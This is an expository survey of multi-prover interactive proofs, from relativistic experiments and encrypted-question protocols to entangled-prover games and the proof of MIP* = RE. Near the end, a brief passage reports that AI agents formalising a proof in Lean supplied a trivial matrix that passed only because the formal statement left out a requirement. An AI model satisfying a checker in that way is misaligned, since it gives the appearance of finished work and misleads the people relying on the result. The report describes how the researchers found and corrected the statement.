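| Distance | 60 m | 390 m | 300 m |
| Time light needs to cover it | 200 ns | 1,300 ns | 1,000 ns |
| Longest time from question to answer | 192 ns | 840 ns | 880 ns |
| Rounds | about 550,000 | about 550,000 | about 220,000 |
| Total running time | about 1 s | about 2 s | 0.22 s |
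| Provers that the soundness proof covers | Share random bits | Share random bits | Also share entanglement |

Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether their protocol stays sound against entangled provers. A version with a third prover does, but according to Weng and colleagues it would take about 10,000 years on the same graph. Their own protocol needs only about twice as many rounds as it would if provers could not change their commitments, because entangled provers who are asked about an edge whose ends have the same colour can avoid being caught about half the time. But their proof assumes that the cheating provers start from some ordinary colouring of the graph and use entanglement only to change the colours they have committed to, so the word "unconditional" in the paper's title is somewhat overstated.

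An error of $e^{-100}$, roughly $2^{-144}$, also leaves a wide margin for leaks. If 100 bits leaked during the whole experiment, the error would still be at most about $2^{-44}$, or one in 18 trillion.

The method suits provers who only have to look up an answer. In the experiment by Alikhani and colleagues, the provers' computation took eight nanoseconds, and most of the delay came from the communication hardware. They believe that with better hardware the two sites could be about a metre apart, and a bank customer could identify himself by spreading his arms to insert a chip into each of two ports. Provers who need a second to think would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the distance to the Moon. Distance also doesn't help in protocols where the verifier has to carry a certified question from one prover to the other.

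### Coordination without messages

Even if no message gets through, the provers' answers may be more closely related than shared random bits would allow. Physicists call a strategy no-signalling if neither prover's answer, taken by itself, reveals anything about the other's question. Let $p(a,b\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the provers answer $a$ and $b$ to the questions $x$ and $y$. The condition for prover 1 is that

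$$\sum_b p(a,b\mid x,y)=\sum_b p(a,b\mid x,y')$$

for every answer $a$, every question $x$ and any two questions $y$ and $y'$ to prover 2. The same must hold with the provers exchanged.

Isolated provers always satisfy this condition, but some strategies that they cannot carry out also satisfy it. In the clause-variable game, for example, no-signalling provers can win every time on any formula. If prover 1 gets the clause $x\lor y\lor z$, it answers "true, true, false" or "false, false, true" with equal probability, and both make the clause true. Every other clause has a similar pair of opposite answers. Prover 2 gives its variable the same value as prover 1 did. Each value on its own is equally likely to be true or false, whatever the other prover was asked, so the provers have sent no message. Repeating the game does not help, since they can do the same in every round.

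Commitments of the 1988 type fail in the same way. Crépeau and Yang describe an imaginary device called a PR-box, with one end at each prover, that lets the provers wait until they open a commitment to choose which bit it contains. The output at each end is random, so the device cannot carry a message. Entanglement can imitate a PR-box only imperfectly, and the soundness proof by Weng and colleagues depends on this limit as well as on the speed of light.

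Some protocols withstand every no-signalling strategy, but they cannot check as much. With two provers and one round, the class shrinks from NEXP to PSPACE, as *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) points out. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum proved that with a polynomial number of provers the class is EXP.

The class cannot be larger than EXP. The no-signalling conditions are linear equations in the probabilities $p(a,b\mid x,y)$, and the chance of acceptance is a linear function of the same probabilities. Finding the provers' best strategy is therefore a linear programme of exponential size, which can be solved in exponential time.

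### One computer and encrypted questions

Provers are unlikely to have a PR-box, but no-signalling provers still matter because encryption can't rule them out when one computer plays all the provers. In this approach, the verifier encrypts each prover's question with a separate key, and the computer works out the answers without decrypting the questions. In 2000 Aiello and others suggested doing this with private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing to its owner which entry it is. Here the databases are the provers' tables of answers.

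The computer cannot read the encrypted questions, but this guarantees only that each answer on its own is almost independent of the other question, which is the no-signalling condition. If the first answer, once decrypted, depended noticeably on the second question, someone who had only the first key could use the computer to learn about the second question, and would have broken the second encryption. Seeing how the two answers are related requires both keys, and the security of the encryption implies nothing about what someone with both keys will find.

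Aiello et al. had no valid security proof. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) gave a proof for protocols that are sound against no-signalling provers. The clause-variable game is not sound against such provers, so encrypting its questions does not guarantee security. With a suitable protocol, a computer can prove the result of a $t$-step computation in one exchange of messages. The computer needs time polynomial in $t$, and the verifier needs time proportional to the input length times a power of $\log t$.

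This brings back the kind of assumption that Ben-Or and colleagues had used a second prover to avoid. The proof by Kalai and colleagues requires encryption that withstands attacks of nearly exponential length, and a prover with unlimited computing power could break it. The method also covers only claims in EXP, not all of NEXP. That includes claims in NP, but the method treats each one as a computation that tries every possible proof, and the prover has to carry out this search even if it already has a proof. Dwork, Naor and Rothblum, in *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents*, report that short two-message arguments for all of NP "have proved elusive, despite extensive efforts".

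Cryptographers have since used encrypted questions to test a single quantum computer, and Asadi and colleagues suggest that a limit on memory could replace the encryption. A computer that gets the two questions one after the other can cheat only by remembering something about the first when it answers the second. If it can store at most $L$ bits between questions, this has the same effect as a leak of $L$ bits, and the verifier can compensate by using more copies of the game. Asadi and colleagues concede that memory is too cheap for this to be practical yet.

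## Provers that share quantum entanglement

Isolated provers can prepare entangled pairs of particles before the questioning starts and each take one particle from every pair. This entanglement breaks some of the protocols described so far, including the clause-variable game. It also lets a verifier check claims that the verifier could not check otherwise.

### Correlated answers without messages

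Take a pair of photons with entangled polarisations. Each prover measures its photon at an angle of its choice and gets 0 or 1. If prover 1 measures at angle $\alpha$ and prover 2 at angle $\beta$, then for a standard entangled pair

$$\Pr[\text{same result}]=\cos^2(\alpha-\beta).$$

At equal angles the results always match, at 45 degrees apart they are unrelated, and at right angles they always differ.

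Each prover's result on its own is a fair coin toss, whatever the other prover does, so prover 2 cannot tell from its photon which angle prover 1 used, or whether prover 1 measured at all. The provers therefore cannot use entanglement to send each other messages.

If the provers used only one angle, a shared random string would work just as well. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that no shared string can reproduce the correlations for several angles.

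### The CHSH game

Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt found the best-known version of Bell's result, which is now usually described as a game. The verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each prover replies with a bit. The replies must differ if both provers received a 1, and must match otherwise.

Without entanglement, the provers can win at most three of the four cases. If their tables give matching answers in the three cases that require a match, all the answers in both tables are the same, so the provers lose the fourth case, which requires different answers. Always answering 0 wins three cases, so the classical value is 3/4.

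Cleve and colleagues give the best strategy for provers who share one entangled pair. Each prover's question determines the angle at which it measures.

| Questions | Replies must | Prover 1's angle | Prover 2's angle | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | match | $0$ | $\pi/8$ | $\cos^2(\pi/8)$ |
| 0 and 1 | match | $0$ | $-\pi/8$ | $\cos^2(\pi/8)$ |
| 1 and 0 | match | $\pi/4$ | $\pi/8$ | $\cos^2(\pi/8)$ |
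| 1 and 1 | differ | $\pi/4$ | $-\pi/8$ | $\sin^2(3\pi/8)=\cos^2(\pi/8)$ |

The angles are $\pi/8$ (22.5 degrees) apart when the replies should match and $3\pi/8$ (67.5 degrees) apart when they should differ. In every case, the provers win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, or about 0.854.

More entanglement would not help. Tsirelson showed that for any entangled strategy with one-bit answers, we can assign a unit vector $u_x$ to each of prover 1's questions and $v_y$ to each of prover 2's, such that $u_x\cdot v_y$ is the probability that the replies match minus the probability that they differ. The provers' chance of winning minus their chance of losing is then

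$$\tfrac14\big(u_0\cdot(v_0+v_1)+u_1\cdot(v_0-v_1)\big)\;\le\;\tfrac14\big(|v_0+v_1|+|v_0-v_1|\big)\;\le\;\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}.$$

The last step holds because $v_0+v_1$ and $v_0-v_1$ are the diagonals of a rhombus with sides of length 1. The squares of the diagonals' lengths add up to 4, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The provers therefore win with probability at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}$, which equals $\cos^2(\pi/8)$. The imaginary PR-box from the last section would win every time.

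### A false claim that passes every time

In the magic square game, the provers claim that they can fill a three-by-three square with zeros and ones so that every row contains an even number of ones and every column an odd number. This is impossible because the total number of ones would be even when counted by rows and odd when counted by columns.

The verifier asks one prover for a random row and the other for a random column. It accepts if both have the right number of ones and agree on the cell they share. There are nine pairs of questions. Classical provers cannot win on all nine, because their answers would then form a complete square, which is impossible. They can win on eight, so the classical value is 8/9.

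Entangled provers can win every time. They share two pairs of particles in a state for which the same measurement on both halves of a pair always gives opposite results. Call the three standard measurements on a particle $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each with the result $+1$ or $-1$. The provers fill the cells by measuring these products:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $XY$ | $YX$ | $ZZ$ |
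| Row 2 | $YZ$ | $ZY$ | $XX$ |
| Row 3 | $ZX$ | $XZ$ | $YY$ |

Here $XY$ is the product of $X$ on the prover's first particle and $Y$ on its second. The prover measures the product directly, without learning the two factors, and writes 0 for $+1$ and 1 for $-1$. The three measurements in a row or column do not disturb one another, so the prover can make them all. Their results always multiply to $+1$ along a row and to $-1$ down a column, so each row has an even number of ones and each column has an odd number, as required. In the shared cell, both provers measure the same product. Each of the two pairs reverses the sign once, and the two reversals cancel, so the provers agree.

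A prover cannot use this strategy to fill in all nine cells, because measuring one cell disturbs every cell that shares neither its row nor its column.

Cleve and colleagues turned the square into a 3-SAT formula with nine variables and 24 clauses, four for each row or column. The formula is unsatisfiable, so by the earlier bound, provers without entanglement win its clause-variable game with probability at most 71/72. Entangled provers win every time, even if the verifier repeats the game many times. With entanglement, the second prover no longer forces the first to behave like an oracle, so the proof that MIP = NEXP fails at this step.

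The graph-colouring protocol can fail just as badly. Cleve and colleagues describe a graph with 32,768 vertices that cannot be coloured with 16 colours, although entangled provers can always convince the verifier that it can. For a ring with an odd number $m$ of vertices and two colours, the protocol remains sound but becomes weaker. Entanglement lowers the provers' chance of failing from $1/(2m)$ to $\sin^2(\pi/(4m))$. With 101 vertices, the chance falls from 1 in 202 to about 1 in 16,500.

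### Proofs that check only whether two bits match

The CHSH game is one of the XOR games mentioned earlier, in which the verifier checks only whether two bits are equal. If the provers share no entanglement, these simple tests can check every claim in NEXP. This follows from work by Håstad, in which the verifier accepts true claims with probability 3/4 and false ones with probability slightly above 11/16.

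If the provers share entanglement, XOR games can check far less. A classical strategy assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every question, and finding even an approximately optimal assignment is NP-hard. Entangled provers' strategies can be described by unit vectors, one for every question, so finding the best one is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in time polynomial in the number of questions. A polynomial-time verifier has at most exponentially many questions, so a computer can find the value of its game in exponential time.

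The class is therefore no larger than EXP. Wehner showed in *Entanglement in Interactive Proof Systems with Binary Answers* that a single quantum prover exchanging two quantum messages with a quantum verifier can replace the two entangled provers. Jain, Upadhyay and Watrous proved in *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (2009) that every problem with such a proof is in PSPACE. Håstad's protocol is therefore unsound against entangled provers unless NEXP equals PSPACE.

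A small change to the game removes this limitation. *XOR Games at Full Tilt* (Cleve, Culf and Taller, 2026) adds one special question for prover 1. When the verifier asks it, the verifier ignores prover 1's answer and checks only prover 2's bit. This makes no difference to provers without entanglement, because prover 1 might as well always answer 0 to the special question. For entangled provers, estimating the value of these games to within about $10^{-8}$ is as hard as the halting problem.

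### Why entanglement can also help the verifier

Entanglement can help dishonest provers cheat, but it also lets honest provers pass tests that provers without entanglement would fail, and the verifier can use such tests. For example, to check a claim that the provers share entanglement, the verifier plays 1,000 rounds of the CHSH game with them and accepts if they win at least 800. Honest provers win about 854. Provers without entanglement win 750 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so they almost never reach 800.

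It was therefore unclear for years whether MIP* was larger or smaller than MIP, or neither. The proof that MIP lies within NEXP does not carry over to MIP*, because it relies on a machine that guesses the provers' tables of answers. An entangled strategy has no such tables, and nobody knew a limit on how many entangled particles a strategy might need. Kobayashi and Matsumoto had shown that the class stays within NEXP if the provers may share only polynomially many qubits (two-state quantum systems such as the photons above).

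The verifier gains nothing from having a quantum computer. Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi (2010), in *QMIP = MIP\**, describe how an ordinary verifier can get two entangled provers to carry out its quantum computations without revealing to them what they are computing. However, Ito and Vidick credit the 2010 paper with suggesting the possibility and a later paper by Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani with the proof.

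### How the multilinearity test survives

Before 2012, the best known lower bound on MIP* was PSPACE, which the verifier can reach by ignoring all provers but one. Researchers had tried to prove a stronger bound by modifying the protocols to limit the provers' use of entanglement, but the gap in acceptance probability between true and false claims shrank as the games grew. In *Entangled games are hard to approximate* (2007), for example, the gap falls with the fourth power of the number of questions.

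Ito and Vidick proved that MIP* contains NEXP, using almost the same protocol as Babai and colleagues. The verifier either runs sum-check with one prover and asks the other two for the values of the multilinear table that it needs at the end of sum-check, or gives all three provers the multilinearity test. As before, the provers cannot tell whether a question about the table is for sum-check or for the multilinearity test.

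The classical proof first fixes the shared random string, so that each prover's answer is determined by its question. This step doesn't work for entangled provers, because there is no string to fix. Each answer may be completely random on its own, with a pattern only in how the answers relate to each other. Ito and Vidick therefore had to find a new way to state that the provers' strategy is close to multilinear.

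They proved that provers who pass the test with high probability are almost indistinguishable from provers who do the following.

1. Each makes the same measurement on its share of the entangled state, whatever its question is, and gets a complete multilinear function. The three functions are almost always identical.
2. Each then answers with the value of this function at the point in its question.

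Since the measurement does not depend on the question, the provers could have made it before the questioning started. The function would then be a shared random string, which does not help them. Only the sum-check prover might still use entanglement, but entanglement is useless to one prover alone, so the classical soundness proof applies.

Ito and Vidick start constructing the measurement on a single line. A prover makes the measurements for two random points on the line in turn, then fits a linear function to the two results. The first measurement could normally spoil the second, but the verifier sometimes sends all three provers the same point and requires their answers to match. If they nearly always do, one prover's measurement can replace another's with little effect on the shared state.

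The construction then adds one variable at a time and, like the classical proof, needs a self-improvement step to keep the errors small. The classical lemma for this step does not carry over, because quantum measurements can be slightly wrong everywhere, as if rotated by a tiny angle. Ito and Vidick instead correct the measurements at each stage by solving an optimisation problem.

The protocol uses three provers and polynomially many rounds, and its error is exponentially small. With a fourth prover, one round is enough, but the error is much larger. Honest provers need no entanglement in either version. The theorem therefore shows that entanglement does not reduce what a verifier can check, but leaves open whether entanglement lets a verifier check more.

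### Self-testing

To benefit from entanglement, the verifier must control how the provers use it. If the provers' chance of winning is close to $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, every step of the CHSH proof above must be close to equality. The diagonals of the rhombus must then have almost the same length, so $v_0$ and $v_1$ are nearly at right angles, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ must point almost along the diagonals. These vectors determine the strategy. As Ji explains in *Classical Verification of Quantum Proofs* (2015), the provers must essentially share one particular entangled pair and make the measurements in the table. Their strategy can differ only in the coordinates used to describe the particles and in extra particles that the provers do not use.

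A classical verifier who sees only zeros and ones can find out what quantum state two untrusted devices hold and how they measure it. This property is called self-testing, or rigidity. Cryptographers use it to certify random numbers, because devices that win the CHSH game more than three quarters of the time cannot be reading all their answers from a list made beforehand.

A single CHSH game tests one entangled pair. In *Low-degree testing for quantum states*, Natarajan and Vidick (2018) constructed a game that tests $n$ pairs with questions of about $\log n$ bits and even shorter answers. A verifier that sends polynomially long questions can therefore control exponentially many particles. The game runs a classical low-degree test for each of two incompatible kinds of measurement and adds a third test of how they are related.

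### Lower bounds up to 2019

Researchers then showed that entangled provers can prove much harder claims, but at first the gap between the chances of accepting true and false claims was too small for MIP*. MIP* requires a fixed gap, or at least one that polynomially many repetitions can widen. Slofstra showed that no algorithm can decide whether two entangled provers can win a given game with probability exactly 1, but his result does not cover games with a gap. Ji reached NEEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs of doubly exponential length, but with an exponentially small gap. *Quantum proof systems for iterated exponential time, and beyond* (Fitzsimons, Ji and colleagues, 2018) extended this to any tower of exponentials, with a gap that shrinks as the tower grows.

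Natarajan and Vidick's self-test gave a result with a constant gap for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the proof is a quantum state. This was strong evidence that entanglement helps, but only if QMA is larger than NP, which nobody has proved. Natarajan and Wright settled the question in *NEEXP in MIP\**. Their protocol uses questions too long for the verifier to write down, so the provers generate them by measuring entangled pairs, and self-testing forces them to measure honestly. Because NEEXP is known to be larger than NEXP, MIP* is larger than MIP.

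| Year | Result | What the verifier can check | Provers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Ito and Vidick | NEXP | 3 | Constant |
| 2016 | Slofstra | An undecidable problem | 2 | None guaranteed |
| 2017 | Ji | NEEXP | 11 | Exponentially small |
| 2018 | Natarajan and Vidick | QMA, with messages of about $\log n$ bits | 7 | Constant |
| 2018 | Fitzsimons and colleagues | Nondeterministic time $2^{t}$, for any tower of exponentials $t$ | 15 | A constant power of $1/t$ |
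| 2019 | *NEEXP in MIP\** | NEEXP | 2 | Constant |

Some of these proofs later needed repair. *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (2020) reports an error in Vidick's analysis of the low-degree test with entangled provers. *Two-player entangled games are NP-hard* (Natarajan and Vidick, 2017) had used that analysis, and *NEEXP in MIP\** relied on the 2017 paper. The 2020 paper gives a slightly different test that can replace the original in most of the later work. Its proof also covers the multilinearity test.

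### One quantum computer instead of two

In 2023 Kalai, Lombardi, Vaikuntanathan and Yang showed how a single quantum computer can play both parts in such a game. Their method uses quantum homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a quantum computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) describes the steps of this method.

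1. The verifier draws both questions, encrypts the first and sends it to the computer.
2. The computer plays prover 1's part under the encryption and returns an encrypted answer.
3. The verifier sends the second question unencrypted.
4. The computer plays prover 2's part and returns a readable answer.
5. The verifier decrypts the first answer and applies the rule of the original game.

A classical computer cannot do noticeably better than two isolated classical provers. After step 2, someone could copy its memory and try every second question, which would give a complete table of prover 2's answers. If this table depended noticeably on the first question, it would help to break the encryption. The table is therefore effectively fixed in advance, so a classical computer wins the encrypted CHSH game at most about 75% of the time, while a quantum computer can win 85%. The verifier can tell them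 apart with an ordinary computer if the encryption is secure. Known schemes rely on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of solving large systems of linear equations whose results contain small random errors.

The argument fails for quantum computers because they cannot copy an unknown quantum state, and trying out one question may disturb the state needed for the next. Kalai, Lombardi, Vaikuntanathan and Yang therefore left open how well a dishonest quantum computer could do. Other researchers answered this question for particular games, including XOR games. In 2025 Kulpe and others proved that the best score in any two-player game approaches the limit for separated entangled players as the encryption gets stronger, at least in the more permissive of the two standard mathematical models of entanglement.

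Such a limit gives no guarantee for any particular key length. *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* (2025) therefore looks for explicit bounds for two players, and *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) does so for any number of players. With more players the protocol needs more rounds, because the computer plays their parts one after another. *Computational Bell Inequalities* (2025) considers encryption that leaks a little about the first question. The leak weakens soundness slightly, but quantum computers can still score well above classical ones.

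Work in 2026 has expanded the cryptography that encrypted games can be built from and the uses they can be put to. A Eurocrypt paper builds them from any trapdoor claw-free function, a function for which it is hard to find two inputs with the same output without knowing a secret. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) replaces the encryption with any protocol that lets an ordinary computer delegate a quantum computation without revealing it, and uses the resulting games in short arguments for claims in QMA. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) uses encrypted games to check a quantum computer's work with resources that grow only slightly faster than the size of the computation.

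## How MIP* = RE is proved and what it implies

In 2020 Ji and colleagues went from doubly exponential proofs to every problem in RE in a single step. They gave a polynomial-time procedure that turns any program $M$ into a game $G_M$ for two entangled provers, such that

$$\mathrm{val}^*(G_M)=1\ \text{ if } M \text{ halts},\qquad \mathrm{val}^*(G_M)\le\tfrac12\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Here $\mathrm{val}^*$ is the entangled value, the highest winning probability the provers can reach or approach when each holds a quantum system of finite dimension. A system of $k$ qubits has dimension $2^k$, and the provers may choose any $k$, so they may come ever closer to the value without reaching it. Every problem in RE reduces to the halting problem, so a protocol for the halting problem gives a protocol for all of them.

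### Searching for a strategy

It is easy to show that every problem in MIP* is also in RE. For any claim, the protocol gives a game whose entangled value is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. A computer can search for a good strategy.

1. For each dimension $d=1,2,3,\dots$ it lists finitely many strategies, each consisting of a shared state and a measurement for every question. It takes the numbers in them from a grid that becomes finer as $d$ grows.
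2. It calculates how often each strategy wins.
3. It stops when it finds one that wins more than half the time.

If the claim is true, some finite-dimensional strategy wins more than half the time, and the search eventually tries one close enough to it and stops. If the claim is false, the search runs forever, which the definition of RE allows.

In the CHSH game, such a search would soon find strategies that win about 85.4% of the time, then look for better ones forever. We know there are none only because Tsirelson proved it. No algorithm can produce such a proof for every game that needs one, because that algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem.

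### Compressing a game

The hard direction starts with an infinite family of games $V_1,V_2,V_3,\dots$, where the verifier needs time polynomial in $n$ to play $V_n$. Ji and colleagues constructed a compression procedure that takes a description of such a family and returns a new family $V'_1,V'_2,\dots$. The new game $V'_n$ replaces the far larger game $V_N$, where $N=2^n$. It has three properties:

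- If $V_N$ has value 1, so does $V'_n$.
- If $V_N$ has value at most 1/2, so does $V'_n$.
- To win $V'_n$ at least half the time, the provers need at least as much entanglement as they would to win $V_N$ at least half the time. They also need a shared state at least as large as $2^{cn}$ entangled pairs, for some constant $c>0$.

The verifier still needs only time polynomial in $n$. With $n=20$, it plays a short game in place of the one numbered 1,048,576.

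Natarajan and Wright's protocol for NEEXP had already compressed a family of games once. It could not compress the result again because its method worked only for a particular distribution of questions, and the compressed games used a more complicated one.

### Provers who draw their own questions

The verifier has no time to write down the questions of $V_N$, so it makes the provers generate them. Suppose the original verifier picks a random line in a space over a finite field and a random point on that line, then sends the line to one prover and the point to the other. The provers share entangled pairs, and if both make the $Z$ measurement on their halves, they get the same random string. One part of the string gives a point $x$ and the other a direction $v$, which together determine a line.

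Neither prover must learn the whole string, or each would know the other's question. The prover whose question is the point should learn $x$ but not $v$. The prover whose question is the line should learn the line but not where $x$ lies on it.

The verifier therefore has the point prover make the incompatible $X$ measurement on the particles that encode $v$. By the uncertainty principle, this erases what the $Z$ measurement would have revealed. The line prover must similarly erase the position of $x$ along the line. The verifier uses self-testing with short questions to check that the provers share the right pairs and measure them as told. In some rounds, it sends both provers a special question telling them to draw their long questions, and each replies with the question it drew and its answer. Ji and colleagues, following Natarajan and Wright, call this introspection.

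The next compression must also generate the distribution of the questions that test the provers' measurements. Ji and colleagues found a class of distributions for which this always works. In this class, the verifier's two questions are both functions of one random string $z$, and each function has at most nine stages. Each stage reads some new coordinates of $z$ and applies a linear map to them. The choice of coordinates and map may depend on the coordinates read earlier only through the results of earlier stages.

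In the example, the function computes the line in two stages. It reads $v$ and keeps it, then applies to $x$ a linear map that depends on $v$ and gives the same result for every point on the line. For any distribution in the class, the verifier can test the provers' measurements with questions from an exponentially smaller distribution. Because the smaller distribution is also in the class, one can compress a family any number of times.

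### Shortening the answers

Introspection leaves the answers as long as before, and each prover now has to send its long question as well. Instead of reading all this, the verifier asks the provers to prove that the original verifier would have accepted, in a form it can check by reading a few places. The proof consists of low-degree polynomials, two of which encode the provers' long answers. Much as in the protocol for NEXP, the verifier tests the degrees, asks for the values at a random point, and compares them. An existing proof format would have produced a distribution of questions outside the class, so Ji and colleagues designed their own.

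A prover needs both questions and both answers to write this proof. The verifier therefore gives one prover both questions, gives the other prover one of them, and compares their answers. This is the oracularisation described earlier, and honest provers who share entanglement can fail it.

In the magic square game, for example, a prover who received both a row and a column would have to measure five cells. The two cells that are only in the row share neither a row nor a column with the two that are only in the column, so measuring one pair disturbs the other. The strategy that wins the original game every time therefore no longer works. If the verifier instead asks one prover for a row and the other for a single cell in it, a prover who gets both questions can answer both by measuring the row.

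Ji and colleagues therefore track an extra property at every step. The property is that whenever honest provers can win with certainty, they can do so using measurements that do not disturb each other for any two questions the verifier may ask together.

### Restoring the gap

These changes weaken the test. If the original game has value at most 1/2, the new one has value at most $1-C$ for some small constant $C$. Repeated compression would soon make this bound useless, so the verifier plays enough parallel copies to bring the bound back to 1/2. Ji and colleagues anchored the games first, because in 2020 nobody had proved that the value of every entangled game decays exponentially under parallel repetition.

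| Stage | Length of questions | Length of answers | Value if $V_N$ has value at most 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game $V_N$ | Polynomial in $N$ | Polynomial in $N$ | At most 1/2 |
| The provers draw the questions | Polynomial in $n$ | Polynomial in $N$ | Below 1 |
| A checkable proof replaces the answers | Polynomial in $n$ | Polynomial in $n$ | At most $1-C$ |
| Parallel repetition | Polynomial in $n$ | Polynomial in $n$ | At most 1/2 |

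### The game that contains its own compression

For a given program $M$, Ji and colleagues define a family of games in which the verifier of $V_n$ does the following.

1. It runs $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ halts, the verifier accepts whatever the provers answer.
2. Otherwise it applies the compression procedure to the description of the family $V_1,V_2,\dots$ itself, and plays the resulting game $V'_n$.

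A standard theorem by Kleene allows a program to use its own text as data, so the second step is not circular. The game $G_M$ is $V_1$.

Suppose that $M$ halts after exactly a million steps. It has not halted after one step, so $V_1$ is a compressed version of $V_2$. In the same way, $V_2$ is a compressed version of $V_4$, and the chain continues:

$$V_1\leftarrow V_2\leftarrow V_4\leftarrow V_{16}\leftarrow V_{65{,}536}\leftarrow V_{2^{65{,}536}} .$$

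In the last of these games, the verifier would run $M$ long enough to see it halt, so the value is 1. Compression preserves this value, so after five compressions $V_1$ also has value 1, even though the verifier never plays any of the larger games.

If $M$ never halts, the chain goes on forever, and the third property of compression bounds the value. To win $V_1$ at least half the time, the provers need at least as much entanglement as for $V_2$, $V_4$, $V_{16}$ and so on, and these requirements exceed any finite amount. Every finite-dimensional strategy therefore wins less than half the time, so the value is at most 1/2. The second property is not enough to prove this because it bounds the value of each game only if the next game already has such a bound, and there is no last game to start from.

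Lin (2025) showed in *MIPco = coRE* that the proof can do without the bound on entanglement. One way to see this is to have the verifier of $V_n$ also spend $n$ steps searching for a strategy that wins $V_1$ more than half the time. If it finds one before $M$ halts, it rejects whatever the provers answer. Suppose the search did succeed first. All the later games in the chain would then have value 0, and by the second property $V_1$ would have value at most 1/2. This contradicts the strategy just found, so the search never succeeds before $M$ halts. If $M$ never halts, the search never succeeds, and $V_1$ has value at most 1/2. If $M$ halts, the later games have value 1 as before, and so does $V_1$.

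### An error, a repair and a machine-checked proof

The first version of the proof relied on the faulty analysis of the low-degree test mentioned in the previous section. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same error affected a quantum counterpart of the PCP theorem. The replacement test from 2020 restored the proof of MIP\* = RE.

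The verifier chooses one of three checks with equal probability. In the first, it sends one prover a random axis-parallel line and the other a random point on that line. The first prover replies with a polynomial for the whole line and the second with a value, and the polynomial must take that value at the point. The second check is the same but uses a line in a more general direction. In the third, the verifier sends both provers the same point and compares their values. The original test was meant to limit the total degree of the provers' polynomial. The new test limits the degree in each variable separately, which is a weaker guarantee but enough for the proof.

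Lu and colleagues had AI agents translate the analysis of this test into Lean. The agents wrote 126,367 lines of code in 63 days. The translation exposed more slips in the repaired proof. One condition was $k\ge md$ but should have been $k\ge 400\,md$, where $m$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the degree and $k$ is an auxiliary parameter in the error bound. Several intermediate bounds were also too small. The corrections did not change the final bound.

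If the provers fail the test with probability $\varepsilon$, that error bound contains a term of at least $10^5\,\varepsilon^{1/40{,}000}$, so it is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-200{,}000}$. Lu and colleagues later improved the exponent to 1/8,192. Any fixed exponent is enough for MIP* = RE, but these numbers make the test impractical.

Vidick then used their library to complete a machine-checked proof of the whole theorem, which he registered in October 2026. According to Ji and colleagues, his proof differs from the written one in minor ways. For example, it uses OpenAI's general theorem on parallel repetition.

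Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its writers intended. At an early stage, the agents of Lu and colleagues had to construct matrices close to a given measurement. They supplied a one-by-one matrix unrelated to the measurement, and Lean accepted it because the formal statement did not mention closeness. The team later corrected the statement, and one of the inventors of the test compared the final theorem with the published one. For MIP* = RE, people still have to check some things by eye, mostly definitions, but this is much less work than checking a paper of more than 200 pages.

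### Tsirelson's problem

Physicists have two ways to describe isolated parties who share a quantum state. In the tensor-product description, used so far in this report, each prover measures only its own system. In the commuting-operator description, which physicists use in quantum field theory, both provers act on one system that may be infinite, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements never matters.

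Every strategy of the first kind is also one of the second kind. Tsirelson initially stated that both kinds allow the same correlations between answers, but others pointed out that this was not obvious. The final form of his problem is whether strategies of the first kind can at least come arbitrarily close to every correlation that strategies of the second kind produce.

MIP* = RE implies that they cannot. Let $\mathrm{val}^{co}(G)$ be the highest probability of winning $G$ with commuting operators. Navascués, Pironio and Acín had found a series of ever larger semidefinite programmes that give upper bounds converging to this number. The search described earlier gives lower bounds that converge to $\mathrm{val}^*(G)$. If the two values were always equal, one could run both computations on $G_M$ side by side. Eventually, either the lower bounds would rise above 1/2, showing that $M$ halts,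 or the upper bounds would fall below 1, showing that it does not. This would solve the halting problem, so the two values must differ for some game.

Ji and colleagues also construct such a game. They let $M$ be the program that computes the upper bounds for its own game $G_M$ and halts if one falls below 1.

- Suppose that $M$ halts. Then $\mathrm{val}^*(G_M)=1$ by the theorem, and $\mathrm{val}^{co}(G_M)$ is at least as large, so it is 1 too. But $M$ halts only after proving that it is below 1. So $M$ cannot halt.
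- Since $M$ never halts, $\mathrm{val}^*(G_M)\le 1/2$.
- The upper bounds never fall below 1, so $\mathrm{val}^{co}(G_M)=1$.

In principle, physicists could play this game to find out which description fits nature, but Lin notes that it is much too large for an experiment. Ji and colleagues believe that $10^{20}$ possible questions and answers would be enough, though they have not proved it.

### Connes' embedding problem

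A von Neumann algebra is a collection of operators, possibly on an infinite-dimensional space, that contains all sums and products of its members and certain limits. Some of these algebras have a trace, which generalises the average of the diagonal entries of a matrix. In 1976 Alain Connes showed that matrices can imitate one particular algebra with a trace, and remarked that they "ought to" be able to imitate a whole class of them. The precise question is whether, for any finitely many operators $A,B,\dots$ from such an algebra and any finitely many expressions in them, such as $AB$ or $ABA$, there are ordinary matrices for which these expressions have nearly the same traces.

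The game that Ji and colleagues constructed shows that the answer is no. In this game, winning with certainty requires the provers to give the same answer whenever they get the same question. One can then describe a perfect commuting strategy by a single set of operators $A^x_a$, one for each question $x$ and answer $a$, in an algebra with a trace $\tau$:

$$p(a,b\mid x,y)=\tau\big(A^x_a A^y_b\big).$$

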